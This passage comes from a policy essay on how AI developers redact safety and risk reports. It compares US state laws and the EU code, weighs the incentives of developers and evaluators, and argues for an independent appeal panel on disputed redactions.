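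METR's generally favourable verdict is therefore decent evidence about Anthropic's redactions in these reports, but weak evidence about companies that have never invited such a review. Even Anthropic doesn't always get an outside review. The commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request one for the August 2026 risk report but hadn't done so.

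### What the law lets developers withhold

The main laws, and the EU's voluntary code, differ most in who gets to see the full text.

| Rule | Grounds for withholding | What the developer must explain or keep | Who sees the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with another law | The nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. The full text for five years | The redaction clause names nobody |
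| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Much the same as California's | The developer keeps it |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security | The full audit report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years | The auditor. State officials receive a redacted copy |
| EU Code of Practice | In the public summary, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards | Model documentation for ten years after release | The EU's AI Office, unless national security law forbids it |

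The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows a redaction only if it is "necessary" on one of the listed grounds. These don't include embarrassment or commercial sensitivity, so a passage like the one METR found, which contained no intellectual property, might not qualify. The bill also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A redaction that left a seriously false impression could arguably break that rule.

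Only the state's Attorney General can sue, however, and the Act doesn't give that office routine access to the unredacted text, so the Attorney General would first need a reason to suspect something. A tip would most likely come from an employee who assesses the risks, since the Act protects such employees when they report what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking by their company. Officials with a specific need to know can also see the confidential summaries of risks from internal use.

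New York began with a stronger version. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the law the governor signed in December 2025 required developers to make their unredacted safety protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. The law also required an annual independent audit. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the amended law to 27 March 2026, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that it no longer requires the audit. The redaction clause that the law firm Davis Polk describes closely follows California's.

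Illinois has brought back the audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the auditor must be competent in the safety of frontier models, the auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The copy sent to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency is also redacted, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor might therefore be the only outsider who would know if the developer removed too much.

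Under the EU Code, by contrast, companies that sign give the AI Office their full model reports and publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks. EU officials can therefore compare the two versions, which American officials mostly can't, but the public may get less information than it does in California.

A law could go further and place evaluators inside AI companies. A resident evaluator could notice things that a company never wrote down, such as the failed scan. But someone who works beside a company's staff every day depends on their goodwill, as METR does to a lesser extent. Lawmakers would still have to decide who controls what the evaluator may publish.

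### Who pays for a mistake

A statistical agency's incentives mostly favour caution. An official can go to prison for disclosing someone's answers, whereas withholding a harmless table leads to complaints from researchers and local governments. Those complaints matter because the agency's job is to publish statistics, and it gains nothing by withholding them.

A developer may profit from withholding a result, since a worrying one could drive away customers or delay a release. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The Act sets a penalty for failing to publish a compliant report but none for publishing a hazardous detail. On paper, this pushes developers towards openness, whereas the census law pushes officials towards secrecy. In practice, the fine probably matters less to developers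 than lost sales, because it is small and nobody routinely checks compliance.

Evaluators are biased too. A dramatic finding attracts attention and funding, and others bear most of the harm if an intruder uses it. So evaluators shouldn't make the final decision on hazards either.

One remedy is to require a reason from anyone who wants to withhold something. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators maximise transparency by default. But this default doesn't help much if the developer is the only judge of the reason.

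### The case for an appeal body

An independent panel could hear complaints that a developer has removed something from an evaluator's findings without good reason, or has refused a qualified researcher access to a model. It could also hear from a specialist who thinks a planned publication is too dangerous.

The first objection to an appeal is delay. METR began its review of the automated R&D section on 6 March 2026 and published it on 8 May, nine weeks later, when the model had been on sale for months. An appeal that took as long would come too late to affect a release. A panel that read only the disputed passage could finish sooner, perhaps within ten working days, and the evaluator could publish the rest of the report in the meantime.

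The other objection is that panel members could leak secrets. If 200 employees already know a secret, three panel members add only 1.5% to the number of people who could leak it. But a panel that heard appeals about every company would learn secrets from all of them, making its members unusually attractive targets for spies. The developer could reduce this risk by showing them the passage in a supervised room and letting them take no copies. Charnock and colleagues note that this precaution is routine in other industries. The panel's rulings could also reveal information. If it announced that it had rejected an appeal because a passage was dangerous, an intruder would know where to look. The panel would reveal less by publishing annual totals instead of individual rulings.

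A panel can reverse a wrongly upheld refusal a month later, but nobody can recall a published weapons method. Disputed hazardous details should therefore stay out of the report until the panel decides, and the panel might then send them to a few specialists and publish only a summary. An embarrassing result should be published unless the developer convinces the panel beforehand to withhold it.

METR's reviews of the two sabotage reports found no redaction that it would have overturned completely and one passage that Anthropic could have shortened. A panel that looked only at marked redactions would have changed very little in those reports, though it might find more to change at a company that had never volunteered for review. A panel would probably be more useful for judging refusals of access and omissions that affect an evaluator's conclusions. It could often decide on a refusal from the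 application and the developer's reasons, without seeing any secrets.

The panel would also need some power over the developer. Evaluators could insist on this in their access contracts, but a developer that disliked the clause could choose a different evaluator. A law would be firmer, but it should limit the panel to individual cases, because a government body with wider powers could impose one rule on everything, as the Department of Commerce did with census statistics.

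The drawbacks seem acceptable when a disputed finding would change an evaluator's conclusion or a refusal stops a serious safety study, but they are too great to accept for every blacked-out line.

### Signs that a release process is failing

A process is probably withholding too much if:

- reviewers who see the full text keep finding "trade secrets" that a competitor couldn't use;
- flattering scores appear in full, while similar but worse ones are missing for "security" reasons;
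- findings regularly come out after the decisions they could have influenced;
- nobody has ever won an appeal, or evaluators are afraid to bring one.

It is probably releasing too much if:

- test readers can work out withheld details from a draft;
- checkers approve unsafe passages that a supervisor has planted to test them;
- private test questions or working jailbreaks turn up online soon after a report;
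- one company's confidential methods start to appear in another company's work after both have used the same evaluator.
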